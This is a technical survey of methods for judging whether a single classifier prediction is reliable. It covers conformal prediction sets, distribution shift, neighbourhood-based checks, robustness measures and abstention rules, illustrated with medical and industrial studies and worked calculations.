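A hospital can guarantee coverage within groups it names in advance by calculating a separate cutoff for each, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. If a patient belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest of those groups' cutoffs. This avoids choosing one reference class but makes the prediction sets larger.

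To calibrate the method with 99 cases for every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes, a hospital would need data from more than 100,000 patients. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that much extra data should use it to improve the classifier instead.

Separate cutoffs for each class work the same way. The method compares the label "death" only with past patients who died, and "survives" only with those who survived. When You and colleagues calibrated by both outcome and predicted risk, coverage of deaths rose from 16.1% to 90.8%. But 63.7% of patients then got a set containing both labels, which doesn't tell a doctor which outcome to expect.

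Good coverage in a group can still hide differences between hospitals. You and colleagues also grouped patients by whether their records included a particular measurement. Across six combinations of data and model, this typically brought the worse-covered group about 1.9 percentage points closer to the target. Within individual hospitals, the improvement was smaller for all three models, and for one it became a slight loss that could be due to chance. One reason is that low coverage at one hospital had cancelled out high coverage at another.

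### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested class-specific sets on a system that reads prostate biopsies. They trained it on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated the sets on 837, and tested them on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners.

In cancer detection, the system made 14 errors without prediction sets. With prediction sets and a 99.9% coverage target, it gave one wrong answer, 618 correct single answers, and 175 sets containing both "benign" and "cancer", which a pathologist would have to resolve.

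One error in 794 tests is an impressive result, but it supports only a claim that the error rate is below about 0.6% at 95% confidence, not that it is 0.1%. The conformal guarantee doesn't establish a 0.1% error rate either, because a 99.9% target for each class requires 999 calibration cases per class, and Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer.

Grading a cancer's severity from 1 to 5 is harder, and experts often disagree. The table shows the results for the 354 test biopsies with cancer.

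| Method | Wrong | One grade, correct | Several grades, including the correct one | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 117 | 237 | – | – |
| Sets with a 67% target | 98 | 174 | 72 | 10 |
| Sets with an 80% target | 62 | 132 | 153 | 7 |

The 80% sets avoided 55 wrong answers compared with the system alone, but gave 105 fewer correct single grades. The loss may be acceptable, since sets with several grades typically contained only two. On a separate collection of 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the 80% sets included 83% of the specialists' individual grades, so the sets reflected real disagreement fairly well.

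The researchers also tested cancer detection on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but 143 biopsies got both labels. None of the 108 benign biopsies that resembled cancer got the single label "benign", so a pathologist would have had to examine nearly all of them.

### Faults in railways and rockets

Engineers use prediction sets to narrow down the possible causes of a fault. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a network that recognises developing faults in track circuits, which detect trains on a section of railway. At a 99% coverage target, the average set contained 1.06 labels. When a set contains two fault types, a maintenance crew can prepare for both.

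The paper also treats a single label as 99% likely to be correct, but the guarantee applies to all sets taken together. Mehrtens and colleagues warn against this mistake, which they have found in several publications. The mistake matters little for the railway. If 94% of the sets have one label, 6% have two, and the 1% of sets that miss the true label all have one label, about 1 in 94 single labels is wrong. It matters much more when most sets are large. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a two-class system can reach 90% coverage even if every single label it gives is wrong, as long as it gives both labels to 90% of cases.

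*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a motor-driven valve on a space launcher, shows how industrial data can depart from exchangeability. The researchers simulated normal operation and three types of fault. Each of these four conditions made up 25% of the development data, but 85% of the final validation cases were normal. As a hypothetical example, if prediction sets calibrated on the development mix had 80% coverage for normal cases and 93.3% for faults, their average coverage would be 90%. On the validation mix, the same sets would have 82% coverage.

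The researchers also cut each simulated valve movement into many overlapping windows, so 240 movements produced 635,440 calibration samples. These samples are far from independent, like camera images from the same scene.

### When the new cases are different

Someone who knows how the population has changed can weight the calibration cases to match. Suppose patients over 70 make up 10% of the calibration cases but 40% of a clinic's patients. Each calibration case over 70 should then count four times, and each younger one two thirds of a time. This weighting reduces precision, because 100 cases weighted this way provide about as much information as 50 unweighted ones. Weighting can't help Patient B, because no calibration case came from her make of scanner. Her score of 0.97 would give her a set with a single label, like Patient A's.

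Olsson and colleagues tested such a change by training and calibrating their system on images from one make of scanner, then running it on 449 slides scanned on another. The sets missed the true label more often than each target allowed. They could detect the change by comparing the distributions of predictions, which took 49 slides, or about a dozen when the laboratory was also new. A hospital could therefore notice the problem within days, but not with the first patient.

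Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is applied to data from a new source. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), researchers calibrated models of chronic kidney disease on one dataset and applied them to hospital records from another. Coverage fell from 97% to as low as 22%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single label to at least 99% of patients, and that label was wrong for about three quarters of them. The paper sensibly recommends tracking coverage as an alarm, but a hospital can do so only after it learns the true diagnoses.

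It is also hard to predict which models will fail. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain classifiers, calibrated on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points for one and 77.1 for another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight cases, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop. The worst failures tended to occur in classifiers that relied heavily on one input, particularly one like a transaction number, whose old values rarely reappeared. However, one classifier that got 43% of its information from a single input lost almost no coverage.

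The usual remedy is to recalibrate. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics, and its prediction sets fell short of their target coverage at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the coverage.

Some hospitals use conformal prediction to screen out unfamiliar cases instead. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, has a conformal module that rejects patients whose data differ too much from its reference data, for example because of a typing error. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before and after two emergency departments began using it. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, sepsis deaths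 in hospital were 17% lower in relative terms after the change. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop, and the comparison can't show how much of it came from the conformal module.

### Acting on two labels, or none

A set of two labels is easy to act on if both call for the same action. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, give the example of a skin image whose set contains melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. The patient needs an urgent specialist appointment in either case.

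If the labels call for different actions, the doctor needs to know how likely each label is, which the set doesn't show. With a cutoff of 0.85, a set containing "healthy" and "diseased" could mean a 15% or an 85% chance of disease. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". Calibrated probabilities at least let a doctor compare the expected harm of each action, so it makes sense to show them beside the set.

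A prediction set with a single label can also be a poor basis for action. With the same cutoff, the reactor classifier's score of 0.03 for "dangerous state" gives a set containing only "normal", even though a 3% chance of danger is enough to justify a shutdown. The engineers could require 99.9% coverage of dangerous states, but they would need at least 999 examples of dangerous states for calibration.

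Li and Yu therefore measure harmful actions separately from coverage. On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, they counted how often a patient with an abnormal lung would get no further care. Adding a penalty for such errors when choosing the sets and actions reduced their rate from 4.68% to 0.54%. But the average loss, which also counts unnecessary care, tripled from 0.39 to 1.18. Giving everyone the safest action would have raised it to 2.94. Their method also limits claims to those the data can support. It made no harmful errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but even the simplest calculation from 42 error-free tests gives an upper limit of about 7%, above their 5% target.

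Prediction sets can also contain labels that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared sets with the opinions of four experts on 438 images from cervical smears taken in rural Kenya. The sets usually contained the correct label, but they often added unlikely ones and matched the experts' disagreements poorly. They were also better at identifying ambiguous images than images unlike the training data.

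An empty set means that no label met the cutoff. Olsson and colleagues say this typically happens when a case is very different from the training data, but the case may instead be ambiguous. With two classes and the simple misfit measure, a set is empty only when both labels have middling probabilities and the misfit cutoff is below 0.5. A cutoff that low is common when the classifier is more accurate than the target requires. None of the 179 rare biopsies in Olsson and colleagues' study produced an empty set.

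An empty prediction set always misses the true label, so the safest response is to treat it as containing every label. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), a study of lung cancer treatment with two possible outcomes, does this. Because the study had few patients, its researchers chose a coverage target of only 80%, expecting that 90% or 95% would produce too many sets with both labels.

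### Identical test results, different behaviour

Two classifiers can have the same coverage on test data but behave differently in use. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this by construction in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Suppose a plant has a leak sensor that reads zero in every test case. One classifier ignores the sensor, and the other is identical except that it gives the sensor a large weight. Because that weight is always multiplied by zero in testing, both classifiers give the same outputs and have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage. When the sensor first detects a leak, the second classifier's predictions change, and they may all become wrong.

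The two classifiers produce the same test results, so no number of test cases could distinguish them. The proof shows that such a pair can exist, but not that real classifiers often have a hidden fault like this. Someone could plant one deliberately, though, by training a classifier to respond to a secret signal. Shakhovska and colleagues also show that the sensor doesn't have to be completely silent. When its readings varied slightly in the test data, the difference in coverage stayed below half a percentage point.

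They conclude that an inspector needs access to the classifier's internal workings, which a hospital or plant that buys a closed product may not have. For this kind of fault, that is true if the inspector relies only on test results from before the classifier is used. Once it is in use, a program that compares each new reading with the test data would detect that the leak sensor had never been active before, without any information about the classifier.

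## Checking a prediction against similar cases and small changes

Comparing a new case with past ones can reveal unfamiliar inputs, such as a sensor that was never active before. If the outcomes of the past cases are known, they can also count for or against the prediction. Another check is to alter the input or the model slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Both checks rest on the assumption that a prediction is likely to be correct if many similar cases support it or if small changes don't alter it. This assumption is sometimes wrong.

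### Density and local fit

Schulam and Saria, discussed in an earlier section, judged predictions by density and local fit. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) turns these two principles into a test for any type of classifier.

1. For each feature, such as age or heart rate, find the borders of the training data.
2. Count how many of the new case's features fall outside their borders. If this is true of mₓ features out of m, the density score is 1 − mₓ/m.
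3. Find the training cases nearest to the new one, and calculate how often the classifier is right on them.
4. Accept the prediction as reliable only if both figures reach thresholds chosen beforehand.

If 3 of 20 features are outside their borders, the density score is 0.85. The accuracy in step 3 measures local fit. A case can pass one check and fail the other, for example if it has many close neighbours of different classes. Shahbazi and Asudeh use a similar pair of checks, and give a weak warning if a case fails one check and a strong warning if it fails both.

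Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that checking features one at a time ignores how they combine. If the training data include toddlers and 90 kg adults, a 90 kg toddler is inside the borders for both age and weight. The local fit check is unreliable when a classifier has memorised its training data, because the classifier is right on nearly all of those cases and its local fit looks excellent everywhere. The method allows the use of separate validation cases, which avoids this problem.

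The researchers tried the test on intensive care records. They trained a classifier only on men, then used it to predict which of 3,166 other patients, 72% of them women, would die in hospital. For comparison, they also used a measure of the classifier's own uncertainty to decide which predictions to accept.

| Predictions | Survivors, correct | Survivors, wrong | Deaths, correct | Deaths, missed |
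|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,658 | 30 | 31 | 447 |
| Accepted by density and local fit | 1,416 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Accepted by low uncertainty | 2,010 | 0 | 0 | 129 |

All 1,424 predictions that passed the density and local fit checks were correct. But only 8 of the 478 patients who died were in this group, so the checks seem mainly to have found people whose survival was easy to predict. The model missed none of those eight deaths, but with so few cases, the true miss rate for deaths that pass the checks could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. About 73% of the rejected predictions were also correct.

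Although the training data lacked women, the checks accepted predictions for women almost as often as those for men (about 44% and 47%). The checks worked better than the uncertainty measure in a two-feature simulation where the researchers moved one class away from its position in the training data. The classifier's AUC was 0.86 on the cases the checks accepted and 0.64 on those they rejected. The corresponding AUCs for the uncertainty measure were 0.75 and 0.72, and it accepted most of the misclassified cases that had moved.

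### RelAI

Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *RelAI*, present a tool that lets a hospital compare its patients with the training data without needing access to those data, which may be private or very large. Their preprint, *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains how the tool works.

RelAI checks density with an autoencoder, a network that encodes a case and then tries to rebuild it from the code. Because the network is fitted only to the training data, it usually rebuilds similar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt case exceeds a threshold, RelAI flags the prediction.

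To check local fit, the developers create artificial cases by adding random noise to the training cases. They label an artificial case reliable if the classifier is accurate enough on the training cases nearest to it, and train a second classifier to predict these labels. The hospital then needs only the autoencoder and the second classifier to check a prediction.

In a simulation, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 cases that the researchers had moved away from the training data. The other 262 were in regions that also contained some training cases.

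They then tested RelAI on a classifier that predicts whether multiple sclerosis will get worse. They trained the classifier on patients who had waited at most 500 days for a diagnosis, but 165 of the 202 test patients had waited longer. They removed the waiting time from the data, so the autoencoder could detect the difference only through other features, such as age and symptoms. It accepted 62 patients, and the classifier did considerably better on them than on the whole test group.

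The patients RelAI accepted had waited a median of 870 days, compared with 1,476 days for those it flagged. But at least three quarters of the accepted patients had waited 563 days or more, so most of them were also outside the range in the training data. RelAI detected some patients who differed from the classifier's training population, but it was a poor test of whether a patient belonged to that population.

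It also accepted 46% of patients from towns, but only 14% from rural areas, 10% from cities, and none of the five non-white patients. These rejections may be justified if the training data contained few similar people, but patients from poorly represented groups would still get less help from the classifier.

### Five methods on the same patients

Most researchers test their methods on different data, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on the same task. A simple model used blood tests, age and sex to predict whether patients at an Indonesian hospital needed inpatient or outpatient care, and was right 73% of the time. Each method scored the reliability of every prediction from 0 to 1, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random divisions of the data.

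One method combines density and local fit by multiplying three numbers:

reliability = density × agreement of labels × agreement of predictions.

Suppose the expected number of training cases within a set distance of a new patient is nine, but there are only six. Five of the six have the label that the model predicts for the new patient, and the model predicts that label for all six. The score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 6/6 = 0.56.

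The table shows results for predictions of outpatient care, the more common class, that scored above 0.9.

| Method | Average number of predictions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 25 | 24% |
| DBSCAN, another clustering method | 63 | 26% |
| Counting nearby cases of the predicted class | 127 | 21% |
| Density and local fit combined | 25 | 8% |

The fifth method, which weighs neighbours that agree with the prediction against those that disagree, gave no outpatient prediction a score above 0.9. About 20% of the predictions in the top band of the model's own probabilities were wrong, so clustering and counting did no better than the probabilities the hospital already had. Counting nearby cases of the predicted class fails because a crowded region can contain just as many cases of another class.

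The combined method did much better, but its 8% is about two errors per run. Its score also isn't the probability that a prediction is correct, since 61% of the outpatient predictions that scored below 0.1 were right.

### "I know", "I may know" and "I don't know"

Virani and colleagues at GE take their approach from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. On one classical account, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. The researchers treat a network's prediction as its belief and look for the justification in similar training cases. They drop the truth requirement because nobody can check it when the network makes its prediction, so their classifier can output "I know" and still be wrong.

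A neural network processes a case in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. The GE method uses these lists to look for similar cases.

1. Choose between one and three layers, preferably one closer to the input and one closer to the output.
2. Run every training case through the network and store its numbers at those layers.
3. Run the new case, and find the training cases within a set distance of it in each layer. These are its neighbourhood.
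4. Collect the true labels of the cases in each neighbourhood. These are the layer's support.
5. Combine the labels from all the layers into one set, called the justification. If any layer has no support, the justification is empty.
6. Compare the justification with the prediction.

In symbols, the support for case x in layer i is

Sᵢ(x) = {label of z : z is a training case and d(hᵢ(z), hᵢ(x)) ≤ εᵢ},

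where hᵢ gives a case's numbers in layer i, d is the distance and εᵢ is the radius of the neighbourhood. The justification J(x) is the union of all the Sᵢ(x), or the empty set if any of them is empty.

| Output | Condition | Example when the network predicts "stable" |
|---|---|---|
| I know | The justification contains only the predicted label | Every neighbour in both layers was stable |
| I may know | It contains the predicted label and at least one other | Some neighbours were unstable |
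| I don't know | It is empty or lacks the predicted label | One layer has no neighbours, or every neighbour was unstable |

The rule is so strict that if 99 neighbours were stable and one was unstable, the output is "I may know", even if someone mislabelled the unstable case.

"I may know" means that similar cases had different outcomes, so another measurement might help. "I don't know" with an empty neighbourhood means that the case is unfamiliar, which can call for a different remedy.

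The outputs depend heavily on the radius. If it is tiny, no case has neighbours and every output is "I don't know". If it is huge, every neighbourhood contains all the classes and every output is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" outputs on validation data. On artificial data with two classes, nearly every case could get an "I know" when the classes barely overlapped, but at most 44% could when they overlapped heavily.

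### The electricity-grid test

The researchers tested the method on the power-grid network described earlier, which gave more confident answers under heavy noise. The network used 13 inputs and was right on 93.7% of ordinary test cases. They compared "I know" outputs with a simple threshold on the network's score, set to accept a similar share of ordinary cases. Then they added random noise to the inputs. The heaviest noise could move each input by up to half its range in either direction.

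| Test data | Accepted by score | Of these, correct | "I know" with a fixed radius | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 99.5% | 61.5% | 99.2% |
| Light noise | 72.0% | 86.3% | 53.2% | 85.8% |
| Stronger noise | 77.0% | 72.1% | 33.1% | 73.8% |
| Heavy noise | 93.3% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 75.0% |

On ordinary data, the GE method had no advantage over the score. Under heavy noise it rejected almost everything, as it should. The 75% in the last row is based on too few cases to mean much.

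With the stronger noise, the share of "I know" outputs fell by almost half, which would have warned an operator that something had changed. But about a quarter of the remaining "I know" outputs were wrong, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 on ordinary data.

The method needed its fixed radius. Virani and colleagues also tried a version that always uses a set number of nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Under heavy noise, it still labelled 77.6% of cases "I know", and only 45.7% of the predictions for those cases were right.

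### Attacked traffic signs

The method did worse against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input, chosen to cause a wrong prediction. The researchers attacked a network that sorts traffic signs into eight types, changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The network had been right on 97.4% of the original images.

The score threshold accepted 63.1% of the attacked sign images, and the network was right on 6.4% of those. The fixed-radius method output "I know" for 14.0% of the attacked images, and the network was right on 1.5% of those. Out of 1,000 attacked images, the method would output "I know" for 140, and the network would be right on about two of them.

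The choice of layers probably explains part of this failure. An attack succeeds by changing a sign's numbers until they resemble those of another type of sign, so by the last layer, all the sign's neighbours may belong to the wrong type. Virani and colleagues therefore warn against using the output layer alone. When they used only that layer, the share of "I know" outputs rose to 18.6%. However, the second layer they used for traffic signs was also close to the output. Earlier layers might have revealed the attack, but searching them can take too much computation.

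Results also vary between tasks. On handwritten digits, a similar attack produced no "I know" outputs, while the score threshold accepted 85.1% of the attacked images, nearly all of which were misclassified.

### What counts as near

All these methods depend on how they measure distance. Suppose a chemical plant has 34 sensors, and engineers scale each sensor's values to have a standard deviation of 1. If the sensors vary independently, two ordinary readings of all 34 typically lie √(2 × 34), or about 8.2, apart. If a failed pump puts one sensor five standard deviations away from its value in a training case, and the other 33 match that case exactly, the reading lies only 5 from the training case. That is closer than most ordinary readings are to each other.

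Virani and colleagues call the gap between mathematical distance and real similarity their most crucial challenge. Measuring distance in later layers can help, because training tends to bring cases of the same class together, but it can also hide a difference that matters. If the later layers of the retinal classifier don't encode the texture that distinguishes one scanner from another, Patient B's scan may have many neighbours there.

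Some measures don't depend on absolute distance. Nicora and colleagues describe the trust score, which removes outliers from each class and then divides a case's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class. Distances of 6 and 2 give a trust score of 3, as do distances of 600 and 200. A high trust score therefore shows that the predicted class is the closest, but the case may still be unlike anything in the training data.

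Having many features makes close neighbours rare. If cases were spread evenly and a neighbour had to be within 5% of each feature's range above or below the new case, about 1% of cases would qualify with two features and about 1 in 10 trillion with 13. Real cases cluster, so the problem is usually less extreme, but engineers may still have to widen the radius until the neighbours have little in common.

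The GE method must also store the numbers that each chosen layer produces for every training case. A search tree keeps the average search time manageable as cases are added, but Virani and colleagues consider exact searches impractical for the large layers of modern image networks. Approximate searches are faster but could miss the only neighbour whose label differs from the prediction.

### How much a model can change before its prediction does

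Resampling the training data shows how much a prediction varies between models that the data could plausibly have produced. Robustness quantification instead finds the smallest change to the model that could flip the prediction, whether or not that change is plausible. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) defines the method for generative classifiers, which estimate how often each class occurs with each combination of features.

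Let p be the model's probabilities. The researchers replace a share ε of them with any other set of probabilities q:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + εq.

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of q stops the predicted class from being the single most likely one. The most damaging q puts all its weight on the second most likely class combined with this patient's features. If p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of the two leading classes combined with those features, the tie comes when

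(1 − ε)p₂ + ε = (1 − ε)p₁, so ε = Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose 2% of patients have a certain combination of symptoms, and 90% of those are ill. Then p₁ is 0.018, p₂ is 0.002, and the robustness is about 1.6%. If only 0.02% of patients have another combination, and 90% of those are ill, the robustness is about 0.016%. Both groups get a score of 0.90, but the prediction for the rarer combination is about 100 times easier to overturn. So this "global" measure also works partly as a density check.

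A "local" version changes the separate probabilities from which a particular type of model builds its answer. For example, a naive Bayes classifier assumes that symptoms are independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose half of all patients are ill. Two symptoms have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 among the ill, and 0.2 and 0.1 among the healthy. The prediction for someone with both symptoms is "ill", and it can flip when

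(0.5 + t)(0.2 + t)(0.1 + t) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, where t = ε/(1 − ε).

The solution is an ε of about 0.32, so someone would have to replace nearly a third of every probability to change the answer.

### Robustness compared with uncertainty

Detavernier and De Bock argue that robustness avoids a problem with measuring uncertainty under distribution shift, which requires a hospital to know how much its patients differ from the training population. The hospital can't know this without labelled cases of its own, but it can calculate a prediction's robustness without them. It still needs some idea of how large the difference is to decide whether a robustness of 0.32 is enough. If the true probabilities lie within that limit, the predicted class is still the most likely one, though the patient may belong to a less likely class.

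Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two robustness measures with six measures of uncertainty on 14 public datasets. For each measure, they removed predictions one at a time, starting with the least reliable by that measure, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all the steps. This average is higher when the errors are removed first.

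Local robustness was the best measure on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes classifiers, and an uncertainty measure was best on the other 8. With generative forests, which are more complex, local robustness was best on 7 datasets and an uncertainty measure on the other 7. The researchers then trained naive Bayes classifiers on only 50 cases and corrupted a fifth of the feature values in the training data. Local robustness was best on 9 datasets in this test, which supports the argument that it is most useful when data are scarce or unrepresentative.

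The global measure did badly on some datasets. On a dataset of heart scans, its average accuracy was 0.57, while every uncertainty measure reached at least 0.94. This is possibly because the global measure favours common combinations of features, even though a rare combination may be easy to classify.

An earlier paper, *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025), found neither approach clearly better, so it averaged each prediction's position in the two rankings. In most cases the combined ranking was the best or a close second. It is a sensible way to decide which predictions a doctor should review first, but it does not give an error rate. The researchers have tested the method only on data made up of categories. They hope to extend it to image classifiers, and the hospital in the retinal example would need that extension to use it.

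### Certified robustness to input changes

Certified robustness concerns changes to the case instead of the model. A certificate with radius r is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

An ordinary test tries some of the possible changes, while a certificate covers all of them, including the ones an attacker would choose.

One way to get a certificate is to calculate how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Virani and colleagues use this reasoning to choose the radius for successive layers. If two cases are ε apart before a layer with weights W, they are at most L√λ × ε apart after it, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ and L limits how much the layer's final step can increase distances. If a network has three layers that can multiply distances by at most 2, 3 and 1.5, together they can multiply a distance by at most 9. The gap between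 two of the network's outputs can then change by at most √2 × 9, or about 12.7, times the change to the input. If the leading class is ahead by 5, no change smaller than 5/12.7, or about 0.39, can alter the prediction. The true limit may be much larger, because the worst case for one layer rarely coincides with the worst case for the next.

Another technique, randomised smoothing, also works on large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and predicts the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy has probability p of being assigned to that class, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The method can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as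 99.9%.

Such a radius can cover only small changes to an image. The traffic-sign images consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and changing each number by 0.05 moves the image a distance of about 2.8 (0.05 × √3072). A certificate with a radius of 0.58 would not rule out the attack in the GE experiment. A new scanner can change an image even more.

### Well supported, stable and wrong

Suppose the reactor's latest sensor reading has 200 close neighbours in the training data. All 200 came from normal operation, and the classifier was right on every one, so the reading passes the density and local fit checks and gets an "I know". But the feed contains a contaminant that none of the sensors can detect, and the reactor is about to overheat. Changing the distance measure would not help, because the readings are the same as in normal operation, so the engineers would need another sensor that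 can detect the contaminant.

The 200 neighbours would be too few even without the contaminant. If they are a random sample of similar states, they support the claim that fewer than 1.5% of such states are dangerous. With the harms assumed earlier, the operators should shut down at a risk of 0.1%. To support the claim that the risk is below that, they would need about 3,000 neighbours, none of them dangerous.

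A stable prediction can still be wrong. The simplest example is a classifier that outputs "normal" for every sensor reading. No change to the input can alter its prediction, so every prediction gets a certificate with an unlimited radius, yet the classifier fails to detect any dangerous state. A more realistic classifier can have the same fault in a smaller region. If it wrongly classifies a scan as healthy and that prediction is certified, it will make the same mistake on every copy of the scan altered by less than the certified radius.

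A small change in the input should sometimes change the prediction. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous above 180 °C, and a classifier is certified to give the same answer at any temperature within 2 °C of 179 °C. If it correctly answers "normal" at 179 °C, it will also answer "normal" at 181 °C, when the reactor is dangerous.

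## Abstaining and referring cases to people

When a check casts doubt on a prediction, the classifier can abstain by withholding the prediction and leaving the decision to a person or another system. Kompa and colleagues compare this to a doctor asking a colleague for a second opinion on an unusual case. Referral takes time, and the second opinion can also be wrong, so developers have to decide how much doubt justifies a referral.

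### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published a rule in 1970 for deciding when to abstain if all errors are equally bad. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1, a correct answer as 0 and an abstention as c. If the most likely class has probability m, answering has an expected loss of 1 − m, so the classifier should abstain when

1 − m > c.

If referring a case to a person is a tenth as bad as making an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile if a referral is at least half as bad as an error.

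The same reasoning works when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose missing a disease does 50 units of harm, a false alarm does 5, and having a specialist read the scan counts as 1. If p is the probability of disease, leaving the patient alone has an expected harm of 50p and flagging her has an expected harm of 5(1 − p). The specialist should read the scan when both figures exceed 1, which happens when p is between 0.02 and 0.80. The classifier can therefore label a scan "diseased" without a specialist when the probability of disease is at least 80%, but it can label a scan "healthy" only when the probability of no disease is at least 98%.

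The penalty for referring a case, c, should include the specialist's own mistakes. If her time counts as 0.02 of an error and she is wrong about 10% of the cases she receives, c is 0.12. The rule also requires probabilities that are accurate for the individual case. Patient B's score of 0.97 would pass even if c were only 0.05, whether or not the score was accurate.

Developers can start with a required error rate instead of a cost, and let the classifier abstain as often as needed to meet that rate. Kompa and colleagues note that either kind of rule can be converted into the other.

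### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Selective error is the error rate among the cases that the classifier decides. If r(X) is a number meant to be higher for more reliable predictions, and t is the lowest value at which the classifier gives an answer, then

selective error = P(f(X) ≠ Y | r(X) ≥ t), and share decided = P(r(X) ≥ t).

The number can be the classifier's own score or come from a check such as measuring the distance to similar cases. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) accepts any number meant to separate wrong predictions from right ones, and argues that researchers should test all such numbers in the same way. Raising t usually lowers the selective error but leaves more cases for people.

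Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a check withholds 1,500 cases, including 400 of the errors. The classifier then decides the other 8,500 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, a selective error of about 1.2%. If people err on 10% of the withheld cases, they make 150 errors, so the whole system makes 250 errors, or 2.5%. The table also shows a stricter check that withholds 3,000 cases, including 450 of the errors.

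| Check | Cases withheld | Classifier's remaining errors | Selective error | People's errors | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary | 1,500 | 100 | 1.2% | 150 | 2.5% |
| Stricter | 3,000 | 50 | 0.7% | 300 | 3.5% |

The stricter check has the lowest selective error but makes the whole system worse, because people get 10% of the additional 1,500 cases it withholds wrong, while the classifier got only 50 (3.3%) wrong. A developer who reported only selective error would choose the wrong check. The ordinary check is worthwhile because the classifier was wrong on 27% of the cases that check withholds, more than the 10% that people get wrong.

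Doctors' error rate on the withheld 10% of scans needs to be measured separately. Doctors who err on 3% of ordinary scans may err far more often on the withheld ones, because blurred or ambiguous scans are hard for people too.

### Safety wrappers

Engineers can add abstention to a finished classifier with a safety wrapper, a separate program that blocks answers it estimates are likely to be wrong. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) explains that this helps because the rest of a system can't detect a wrong answer but can easily detect a missing one and react.

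Let ε be the classifier's error rate. If the wrapper blocks errors amounting to a share φₘ of all cases, and correct answers amounting to a share φ꜀, then errors in a share ε − φₘ of all cases still get through, and

selective error = (ε − φₘ) / (1 − φₘ − φ꜀).

In the example with 10,000 cases, ε is 5%, φₘ is 4% and φ꜀ is 11%, which gives 1% / 85%, or about 1.2%.

Zoppi and colleagues built SPROUT, a wrapper around a classifier that combines nine measures of uncertainty. Some concern the case itself, such as how many features lie outside their usual ranges or how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. Others use the classifier's probabilities, the classes it gives to nearby cases, or the answers of additional classifiers. They used one measure in three versions, so each prediction got 11 numbers. A random forest then used these numbers to pass or block the prediction.

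The forest was trained on more than 13 million predictions that eight types of classifier had made on 29 datasets, mostly about network attacks, faked biometric readings and failing hardware. It was tested on 1.8 million predictions from four other datasets. The best result was for a logistic regression that got 22.63% of cases wrong on a dataset of network attacks. SPROUT blocked 22.64% of its answers, including every wrong one.

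SPROUT did much worse with a decision tree on another network dataset. It blocked about 12% of the answers, but only 60% of those were wrong. It let through half of the tree's errors, so about 8% of the answers that passed were wrong.

Five of the 11 numbers came from training additional classifiers, and these accounted for 87% of the forest's measured reliance on its inputs. The wrapped classifier's highest probability accounted for less than 3%. SPROUT may therefore succeed mainly where another classifier does better than the wrapped one. If so, an engineer should also consider using the better classifier instead.

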